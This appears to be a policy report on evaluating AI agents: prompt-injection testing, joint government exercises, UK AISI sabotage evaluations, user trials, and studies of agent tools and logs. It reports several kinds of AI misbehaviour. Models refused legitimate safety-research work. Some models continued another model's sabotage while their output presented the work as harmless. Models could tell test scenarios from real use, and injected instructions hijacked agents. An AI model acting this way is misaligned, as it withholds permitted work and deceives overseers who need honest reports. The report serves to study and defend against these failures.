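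Newer models resist these attacks better, but some still succeed. Of a set of successful attacks from the competition, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks made directly in chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text as well as training the model to resist it. For example, the payments agent could be allowed to read any email but prevented from changing bank details in response to one.

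### Reading the whole course of action

Testers can record a harmful action fairly easily, but it is harder to judge an agent that starts to do something harmful and stops, or that avoids harm by accident.

The international network of institutes published its third joint testing exercise in July 2025. All of the network's ten members except the US took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models. The exercise relied largely on public test material and identified the models only by letters. Buyers therefore can't use the results to decide which product to avoid, and no named developer received a public list of faults to fix.

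Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks, which the participants ran in nine languages on two models with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests. Others were harmless requests in which the agent came across planted instructions. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to email private information to one of two contacts with the same name. A careful agent would ask which person the user meant.

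The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. These low pass rates reflect incompetence as well as danger. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in ambiguous tasks, couldn't operate the tools. In English, the agent failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because it couldn't carry them out properly. With only 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight percentage points in either direction, so most of the differences between languages mean little.

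The exercise more reliably showed that testers need to read an agent's whole trajectory, including its reasoning and every action it took, as well as the result. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed them for complying in part, but some of the AI models used as judges passed them because the harmful task was unfinished. In another case, an AI judge noted that the agent had started the task but still recorded the result as an outright refusal.

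Agents could also pass for the wrong reason. Some copied the planted instruction as if it were ordinary text, without recognising it as either an order or an attack. They did no harm in the test, but the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a better-written attack. If the payments agent instead tries to send money to a thief and the bank's website crashes, the company loses nothing, but the agent needs the same repair as one that succeeded.

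Reading trajectories takes a lot of work. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. Humans also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions before the test begins. UK AISI has since released software to help, including Transect, which the institute describes in *Updates on AISI's work* as a tool for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation against the transcript.

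The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests. Transcripts showed that agents had encountered bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Anyone looking only at the scores would have attributed all of those failures to the agents.

In 2025, doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), helped them solve almost no additional tasks. By 2026, UK AISI was finding that larger token budgets did raise measured capability, so an institute that had kept the old limit would have underestimated newer agents.

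Korea and Singapore have also jointly tested whether agents can complete ordinary customer service and office tasks without leaking sensitive data. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports the results. The test is closer to what most deployers need to know because it doesn't depend on an attacker.

### Checking whether models sabotage their work

UK AISI has also tested whether models misbehave when nobody attacks them. Its scenarios concern AI companies, which use agents to help with safety research. An agent that secretly did this research badly could leave later models less safe.

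In November 2025, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* presented results for three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give the full method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and add OpenAI's GPT-5. They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help study, monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model. They varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research might lead to the model being replaced. Another AI model supplied the results of each action and played the human colleague in scenarios that included one.

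The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. A developer can act on this finding because an open refusal is easy to reproduce and examine.

The absence of sabotage is harder to interpret, because the models may have recognised the test. To make the scenarios more realistic, the researchers studied the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and built an imitation of its software. They then ran real tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code in the imitation. When they asked models to pick out the test from a pair of sessions, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

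The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, seemingly in large part because of their subject matter. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it appears to. If a real assignment on the same subject would also make the model suspect a test, it could still behave similarly in both cases. This argument holds only if the real assignments resemble the simulated ones. The researchers also warn that their tests could miss a model that waits until it is confident it won't be caught.

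UK AISI repeated the work with 297 scenarios in April 2026. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release, and of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 after theirs. Again, no model started sabotage on its own. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, a clear change from the earlier models.

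This time the testers added a second test. They gave each model a record of work that another model had begun to sabotage, to see whether it would correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. The situation is artificial, but in a company that uses several agents, one could inherit another's bad work.

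More worryingly, in 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview was given reasoning about sabotage and carried on with it, its own reasoning discussed the sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. A tester who saw only the output would probably have missed this mismatch, so testers need to be able to read the model's reasoning for this kind of test. In the 2025 study, UK AISI had that access for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5.

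UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in its 297 scenarios, but all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Even if they couldn't, the rule of three would put the rate of such sabotage below about 1%, counting each scenario as one trial, and only for work that resembles the scenarios. The scenarios tested only for research sabotage and weren't designed to detect other misconduct, such as the unsanctioned action that agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests took against real people and organisations in July 2026.

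Ordinary users had no part in these scenarios either. The models in the 2026 study worked alone, and in the earlier study another AI model played any human colleague. Tests of product safeguards have the same gap. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT Agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, which is a good result but doesn't show whether a busy clerk would read the request before clicking "yes".

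## Experiments and supervised trials with people who use agents

Requiring an agent to ask before every payment provides no protection if the person approving the requests doesn't read them. Testers can count the requests without human participants, but they need participants to learn how people respond to the requests, which tasks people hand over, whether they notice an agent's mistakes, and when they stop checking its work.

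The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which could make the process hard for the user to follow. The paper also suggests that a conversational style could lead people to trust agents too much, and that people who delegate decisions could gradually lose the skills they need to spot errors. These are predictions from a foresight exercise, which experiments could test.

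Some researchers at AI companies also want such experiments. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, notes that every agent product has to ask users enough questions before acting to avoid serious mistakes, but not so many that it loses the convenience people wanted. The paper calls for randomised trials of how long-term use of agents affects people. It also suggests trusted-tester programmes, in which selected users try a product under real conditions to uncover its weaknesses.

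### A trial of approval requests

A randomised trial could compare three versions of the payments agent. The first pays without asking for approval, though the clerk can review and cancel any payment. The second asks for approval every time. The third asks only when a supplier's bank details have changed, and shows the old and new account numbers side by side.

The researchers recruit 240 clerks and randomly assign 80 to each version. Every clerk processes the same 500 invoices with dummy money, 50 a day for ten working days. Ten of the invoices ask for payment to a new account, and one of those ten comes from a simulated thief. Because the clerks are assigned at random, a large difference between versions in how many clerks stop the thief is probably due to the product.

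The researchers also have to count the genuine payments that clerks stop, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every thief.

The number of clerks a study needs depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If clerks catch the forgery with probability p₁ in one version and p₂ in another, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)². This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers need about 80 clerks per version to tell a 60% catch rate from an 80% one, and about 1,090 per version to tell 75% from 80%.

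Each clerk sees 500 requests in the second version and ten in the third, and in both only one matters. A clerk who has approved 499 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too, so clerks who are asked less often may catch more thieves. The DRCF regulators recommend clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval, and a trial like this could help decide where to set them.

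A cheaper experiment, with several forgeries in one afternoon, would probably make clerks seem more careful than they are at work, because clerks who have just caught one forgery will look harder for the next. Even a ten-day experiment can't show what happens after six months without a mistake.

The developer can build the three versions and supply logs showing, for example, how long each request stayed on the screen. The government body can recruit clerks from companies that use rival products, fix the method of analysis in advance, and publish the result even if the developer's preferred version does badly. This independence matters because a developer that sells convenience has a reason to favour fewer interruptions. Developers can run such comparisons on their own customers, and can already learn something from their logs about how users supervise agents, but outsiders learn only what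 the company decides to publish. The clerks' employer also has to help, since the workload it sets determines how long a clerk can spend on each payment.

*Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (2026), a planned trial that researchers at Harvard Business School registered in February 2026, concerns how the design and governance of agents affect quality and productivity inside a company. Such a trial could show how much a rule about human approval reduces output. If the researchers counted the mistakes that people let through, it would also show what the rule prevents.

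### Time saved and mistakes missed

The UK government has already run a randomised trial of AI at work, but the trial measured productivity. For *AI and the future of work* (February 2026), UK AISI recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants. The institute gave a randomly chosen group access to a language model released in early 2025, while the rest worked without AI. The tasks imitated common office work: monitoring a process, specifying equipment, planning and prioritising, and explaining information to others.

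On average, people with AI scored 25% higher for quality and earned 61% more points per minute. AI raised quality by 22% on the monitoring task and 23% on the specification task. On the explaining task, it didn't improve quality, but people finished 42% faster. It made no clear difference to planning, though the human and AI graders also agreed least on that task. UK AISI treats all these figures as preliminary because the sample was small.

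The participants used a language model and didn't supervise an agent. UK AISI plans to test agents on the same tasks "with minimal human input", which would show how much work agents can do alone but would again leave out the supervisor.

The measure of productivity would also need to change. With points per minute, ten points in five minutes counts the same as 20 points in ten. A clerk who approves 50 payments in a minute would score very well even if one payment went to a thief. UK AISI could adapt its method by planting errors in the AI's work and counting the errors that participants let through.

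Government departments have tested AI tools on far more staff, mainly to decide whether the tools are useful. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports that 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) saved an average of 19 minutes a day in a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and 73% reported better work. DWP acknowledges that it didn't assign licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial, and relied on staff's own reports. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) describes a trial with 1,000 staff at the Department for Business and Trade, which found that most users saved time but produced no evidence that productivity rose. Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) describes a trial that offered 2,500 licences across central government and combined surveys with telemetry, the usage data that software records automatically.

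These trials produced evidence about adoption. They can help a department decide whether to buy a tool, and they give some idea of how many people would be exposed if it had a fault. They are a poor guide to the risk, because someone who overlooks an AI's mistake will sincerely report that the work was good. Telemetry has a similar weakness, since a user may accept a suggestion with or without checking it.

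### How people talk to AI systems

Two other UK AISI studies concern risks in conversation. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), which had no human participants, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user when it should be critical. The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. An AI model rewrote each question as ten statements that varied in how certain the speaker sounded, whether the speaker said "I", and whether the claim was positive or negative. The researchers gave the questions and statements, 440 prompts in all, to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the replies.

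*Ask Don't Tell* found almost no sycophancy in models' replies to questions. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale, and the models became more sycophantic as the speaker sounded more certain. Telling a model to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. UK AISI's post on the paper therefore recommends that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. It also advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

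A clerk might follow this advice by asking the payments agent whether an invoice is genuine instead of telling it that the invoice looks fine. But it's uncertain whether the finding applies here, because the study used questions without a clear answer, while an invoice is either genuine or forged. The study also tested single chat replies, not agents at work. Its two graders gave noticeably different scores, although this didn't change the direction of the results.

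The other study gives a further reason to be cautious about machine-written prompts. For UK AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, 784 people from 49 countries imagined situations such as a customer service chat or a conversation on a dating site, then typed or spoke what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. They produced 3,152 questions in five languages.

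Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call or requested a cupcake recipe. The human questions varied much more than a set of machine-written ones, even when the researchers compared only the direct questions. UK AISI concludes that tests based on synthetic questions will probably misrepresent how models behave with real users. The same objection applies to *Ask Don't Tell*, which lists human-written prompts as a subject for future work.

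The institute then put the questions to 17 text models and six speech models. When people asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in replies, and the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. Adding "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt cut disclosure to between 3% and 27% across all the models.

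This last result matters for collaboration with developers because a developer can train a model to be honest about what it is, and a deployer can undo most of that with one sentence. Testing the model without the deployer's instructions would miss the problem. *RealityTest* covered chat and speech, but the same could happen to other safeguards in an agent if a deployer's instructions can override them.

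In the US, NIST has come closer to observing ordinary use. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines scripted prompts, red-teaming and field tests, which NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes as a way to investigate how people use AI in everyday life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot for which five organisations submitted seven applications.

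Field testers used a chatbot to learn about a television series without reading spoilers, to plan a meal that suited their diet, and to plan a trip. They then rated its accuracy, whether they trusted it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Across all three kinds of test, seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. NIST (2025) combined the labels and ratings into risk scores from 0 to 10, and published three examples:

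| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A higher score means more risk. NIST cautions against comparing one application's scores with another's, because the tasks differ. But each application did worst in a different kind of test: the travel planner in red-teaming, the television guide in the field test, and the meal planner with scripted prompts. If NIST had used only scripted prompts, the television guide would have looked much safer than it did when people used it.

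The field tests also offer weak evidence that users overlook faults. For the travel and meal planners, the part of the score based on annotators' labels was nearly twice as high as the part based on users' ratings. For the television guide, users judged more harshly than annotators. But the two groups answered different questions, and NIST was still developing ways to express the uncertainty in its scores. NIST could learn more by checking each conversation for replies that users rated as accurate but in which annotators found errors.

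NIST had announced that ARIA's first activities would include the use of AI agents, but the pilot's instructions for field testers described each application as a chatbot. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA evaluation. An organization testing agents this way could replace the pilot's meal plan with a grocery order and see whether people noticed a wrong ingredient before the agent paid.

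### Trials with real customers

In a supervised trial, a firm uses a product in real or realistic conditions while a regulator or agency observes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one such programme, AI Live Testing. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing*, the programme is meant to make firms confident enough to deploy AI in ways that help growth and consumers, and to help the regulator understand risks and how to reduce them.

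The first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*, they explored uses such as debt resolution and financial advice. The second group of eight, which included Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. FCA (2026) lists payments by agents, money laundering checks and help with investments among the second group's uses. Advai, an AI testing company, works with the firms on managing risks and monitoring systems in use. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials take place in a controlled live market with real customers.

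The FCA's AI Live Testing covers agents, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from paid volunteers. But the participating firms are probably more careful than the average firm, because they applied to join and the FCA selected them, and they know the regulator is watching. The FCA's announcement doesn't mention random assignment or a common measure of errors. Without a comparison, a low error rate could come from a good agent, a good approval screen or unusually attentive staff.

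A bank could add a comparison by randomly assigning customers different approval screens. It couldn't ethically expose them to planted fraud, so it would have to wait for real mistakes, which might take a very large number of transactions.

No AI company with a testing arrangement with the UK or US government is on the FCA's lists of participants. The FCA's programme therefore mainly involves the regulator and deployers, unlike the joint security tests, which are mainly between the institutes and developers. The UK government's pilot of a GOV.UK assistant with Anthropic and Singapore's sandbox work on agents do include developers. A developer in such a trial could give different users different versions of the product. To produce evidence about risk, the organisers would need to publish how often users caught the agent's mistakes, as well as how many people used it and liked it.

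In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collected examples of good and poor practice from AI Live Testing and the regulator's other work. A full evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator sees firms moving from experiments to deployment and is mainly concerned about agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed. Many firms will therefore have made their first decisions about approval and oversight before the evaluation is published, but it will probably be early enough to influence later ones.

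### Why security gets more joint study

Governments and developers have published more joint work on attacks than on the people who use agents. As a rough indication, UK AISI's list of posts had 13 labelled "Red Team" and five labelled "Human Influence" by late October 2026, though many posts have no label and one post may represent much more work than another. The five on human influence cover sycophancy, disclosure of identity, persuasion, political information, and whether people want AI to seem human. They are mostly about conversation, and none of their summaries names a developer as a partner. UK AISI's newer research with Microsoft on conversations in sensitive contexts may begin to change this.

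One reason is probably the time these trials take. A red team can repeat an attack on an agent thousands of times, while the trial of approval requests would take 2,400 days of clerks' time to observe 240 decisions about a forged invoice. The results are also harder to judge. A red team can see whether an attacker gained control of a computer, but whether a clerk trusts an agent too much depends on how often the agent is wrong and how long its work takes to check.

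Developers also have less to gain from trials with users than from security testing. OpenAI could fix the hijacking vulnerability within a business day and announce that its product was safer. If a trial showed that clerks ignore approval requests, the remedy might be a slower product or a warning to customers, neither of which helps sales. The US centre's mandate emphasises cybersecurity and weapons, so it has little reason to raise the subject.

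There is a good argument for putting security first, since one vulnerability can expose every user of a product. But many attacks on agents also depend on what a person does. Suppose a forged invoice gets a payments agent to request approval for a payment to a thief's account in 10% of attempts. The thief succeeds in 4% of attempts if clerks approve 40% of those requests, and in 9% if they approve 90%. A joint security test can measure how often the agent makes the request, but the testers have to assume how often clerks approve it.

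Testers could, at modest cost, show a few hundred clerks the approval request from a successful attack during simulated work and measure how many approve it. With 300 clerks, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The clerks would probably be more alert than usual, so the true approval rate is likely to be higher than the measured one.

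## Measuring how deployed agents are used

Researchers need data from real deployments to learn how many companies let an agent send money. An experiment with clerks can measure how often people approve a payment to a thief, but it can't show how common such agents are. Governments can collect some of this data without developers' permission, because programmers publish many of the tools that agents use.

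In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 of these tools, which programmers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein, also first author of the 2024 proposal, did the work at UK AISI in collaboration with the Bank of England.

### Counting what agents can do

The tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A programmer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that gives agents access to a service such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet. The server lists its tools and describes each one. A server for an accounts department might have one tool that looks up a supplier's bank details and another that changes them.

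Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The searches found 73,338 candidates, of which 19,388 passed checks for duplicates, popularity and clearly described tools. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web. Reasoning tools analyse information or make plans. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning also sorted samples of the tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

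Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% in 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's blog post about the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%, but the paper gives 27% throughout. Several of the post's other numbers also differ slightly from the paper's, so the post probably used an earlier version of the data.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Nearly all of these downloads included the ability to act. This shift makes agents harder to monitor by counting tools. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent with a browser could pay an invoice or download malware. Stein expects tool counts to be less informative about particular industries if general-purpose tools keep spreading.

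To estimate how much harm an action could do, Stein matched the tools to occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. It scores each occupation from 0 to 100, based on how much workers say their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein treated scores above 75 as high stakes. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance, however, had more action tools than the overall pattern would predict.

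That pattern is weak, however, because an occupation's stakes explained only about 3% of the variation in its number of tools. The study also gives each tool the score of the whole occupation, even if the tool does a minor part of the job. The medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

### What downloads leave out

Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download records an installation, so a programmer who sets up the same server on ten new machines may count ten times as much as a company that installs it once and uses it all year. The figures also exclude servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

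The 65% figure also depends on counting each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If an accounting server has one tool that reads invoices and four that change records, each installation counts as one perception and four actions, even if the agent only reads invoices. On npm, one of the two download sites in the study, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so a few popular browser tools could explain much of the rise. The study is good evidence that programmers increasingly install tools that can act, but weaker evidence of how often agents use them.

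Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of server downloads. This probably overstates its share of agent use, because programmers are the most likely to install tools this way. Stein's comparison with other sources gives lower figures. Programming made up 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, and computing and mathematical work made up about 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent.

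The result most relevant to the Bank of England is the growth in servers that can execute payments, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026 by the paper's count. The blog post, whose data end a month earlier, reports a rise from 46 to over 1,200. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be impossible to reverse.

The number of payment servers multiplied by about 34 in those 13 months, but this growth is less striking because the total number of public tools multiplied by about 36. Publishing a server has also become easier. Stein found signs that AI coding agents had helped write 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Some of the 1,578 payment servers may have hardly any users.

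On April 1, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed tools such as agents in ways that posed a systemic risk (Insurance Journal, 2026). This is compatible with Stein's count because a programmer can publish a payment tool without any bank adopting it.

The method's main advantage is speed. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A Coinbase wallet for agents appeared there in January 2025, months before the company announced one on its website. Surveys of regulated firms had still not recorded such wallets when Stein wrote. Stein therefore recommends counting tools first, to decide where interviews and requests for usage data would be worth the effort.

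UK AISI could also publish what it found, including the names of servers, and repeat the count without negotiating with anyone. But the manufacturer's payments agent might never appear in the count. The company that sells the agent has probably built its own private connections to banks and accounting software, and it has no reason to put them on GitHub.

### What developers' logs add

A developer's logs can show whether an agent used a tool, what it did next and whether a person stepped in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from the company's own Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual requests to use a tool) by agents that customers had built on its models.

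When Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, the agent asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving any actions manually in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop checking each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

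That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions aren't a random sample of those who start. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the product but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of automatic approvers doubles to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic could test this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

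Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had received enough help to continue alone. The counts don't show how many serious mistakes users missed.

Turn lengths show why detailed logs are useful. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the length of the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat as the number of users grew. A government that asked only for the median would have missed this change among the people who delegate most.

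Customers' own agents do a wider range of work, but Anthropic knows less about them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of their tool calls. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a human in some way, though this is an upper limit because the model that classified the calls mislabeled some as involving a human. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether a financial trade had taken place.

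Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate calls from a customer's agent into one session. If the manufacturer's payments product runs on Anthropic's model, Anthropic may process the call that reads the forged invoice and the later call that changes the bank details without knowing that they are part of the same session. The maker of the payments product is much better placed to connect them. A government that sought logs only from model developers could therefore receive logs of every call in an incident and still be unable to reconstruct it.

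Developers have an interest in how people read these results because they would benefit if customers delegated more to agents. Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments.

Anthropic also uses its findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. Its case is good for coding, where people can test the work before releasing it, but weaker for payments, because nobody can test a bank transfer before sending it. Anthropic acknowledges that the way people supervise agents may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

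The approval figures were soon out of date. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default for most subscription plans. In auto mode, the software decides which actions to block, so users no longer have to approve each one. Anthropic reports that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval.

Part of the evidence came from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. Companies with confidential financial records may be less likely to agree, so the results may not apply to them. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

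Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than 100.

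In accounts work, a clerk might decide which invoices to pay and let the agent decide where to find the account numbers. A thief would exploit the second decision, though it seems minor. A count of decisions would give both equal weight.

The study also found that people who seemed to know little about their task succeeded less often. Novices had 15% of their sessions end in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These findings could help developers decide who needs more guidance.

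Anthropic checked some of the model's judgements against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model classified as creating or changing code contained code changes. Judgements about expertise are harder to verify. The study excluded sessions in which the agent runs without a person present, such as when it pays invoices overnight. These sessions account for a substantial share of use.

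### Studying logs without reading them

Agent logs can contain customers' names, contracts and passwords, so developers need ways to study them without giving staff unrestricted access. Anthropic has a model read the logs and lets researchers see only summaries of groups of logs.

In the February study, a model examined each tool call with the surrounding conversation and scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Software then grouped similar calls, averaged the scores in each group, and removed groups with too few calls or too few customers. The researchers could learn, for example, that agents were retrieving patients' medical records, and how risky this seemed on average, without seeing any patient's record. But they also couldn't read the original calls to check the model's scores.

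The minimum size protects privacy because a group with one or two customers might reveal who they are. It also removes uncommon uses, and a new risk may begin as one. Suppose each developer hides any group with fewer than 20 customers, and a new invoice scam affects 12 customers at each of five developers. The scam would be missing from all five published reports. If the developers sent their counts to one agency, and the agency applied the minimum to the total, the scam would appear as a group of 60. But the agency would hold the small counts that the developers leave out of their reports to protect customers.

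Companies also screen usage for abuse and can examine flagged sessions, so a developer's safety team may still find the scam if the screening software detects it. Aggregated studies are better for tracking common patterns, such as how many users approve payments automatically.

Removing names from usage data does not always hide users' identities. *Visibility into AI Agents*, the 2024 paper on identifiers and logs, warns that the times and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider identify its user. A payment of an unusual amount to a specialist supplier could reveal the manufacturer even if the record didn't name it. Stein and colleagues recommend that agencies limit who can see personal data and that data-sharing agreements be clear to users.

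### What developers make public

Few companies publish anything as detailed as Anthropic's studies. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They recorded 45 facts about each, from its price to whether users could stop it mid-task. They used documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test the agents' behaviour.

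Developers were fairly open about what their products could do and much less open about safety. Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. For 135 of them, the researchers found no public information. The gaps were largest for the business products that a manufacturer would be most likely to buy:

| Type of agent | Agents in the index | Safety entries with no public information |
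|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 44% |

Of the 30 agents, only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's capabilities and safety) that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. The researchers found documented testing by outside organisations for three. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety items, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on only one.

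The index also covered what customers can see of their own agents. Ten products showed detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six summarized its reasoning. Twelve either had no way to monitor usage or only warned users when they reached a limit.

Other companies often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. For 21 products, the researchers found no documentation that the product discloses by default that it is an AI. Six were designed to look like an ordinary person using the Chrome browser. This makes it harder for a bank or a website to collect its own data on agents.

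A missing entry means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so the company may still have done the work. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for a single purpose, such as payments. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that governments may need to set requirements.

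### What governments could ask for

Governments could ask for much of the missing information directly. In their 2024 paper, Stein and colleagues list nine kinds of data that an agency could start requesting and give a use and a drawback for each.

| Data | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of use | Decide which applications to study | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Find critical sectors that rely heavily on AI or on a few suppliers | May reveal business opportunities to competitors |
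| Use by location | Compare economic effects between regions | May reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| Time when a model is unavailable | Reduce the harm from outages | Competition already encourages reliable service |
| Purpose of requests, such as screening job applicants | Decide which uses regulators should examine first | May reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| Extent of tool use | Judge how far a system could act by itself | Choice of tools may be a trade secret |
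| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Study over-reliance, flattery and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who agree to share may not be typical |
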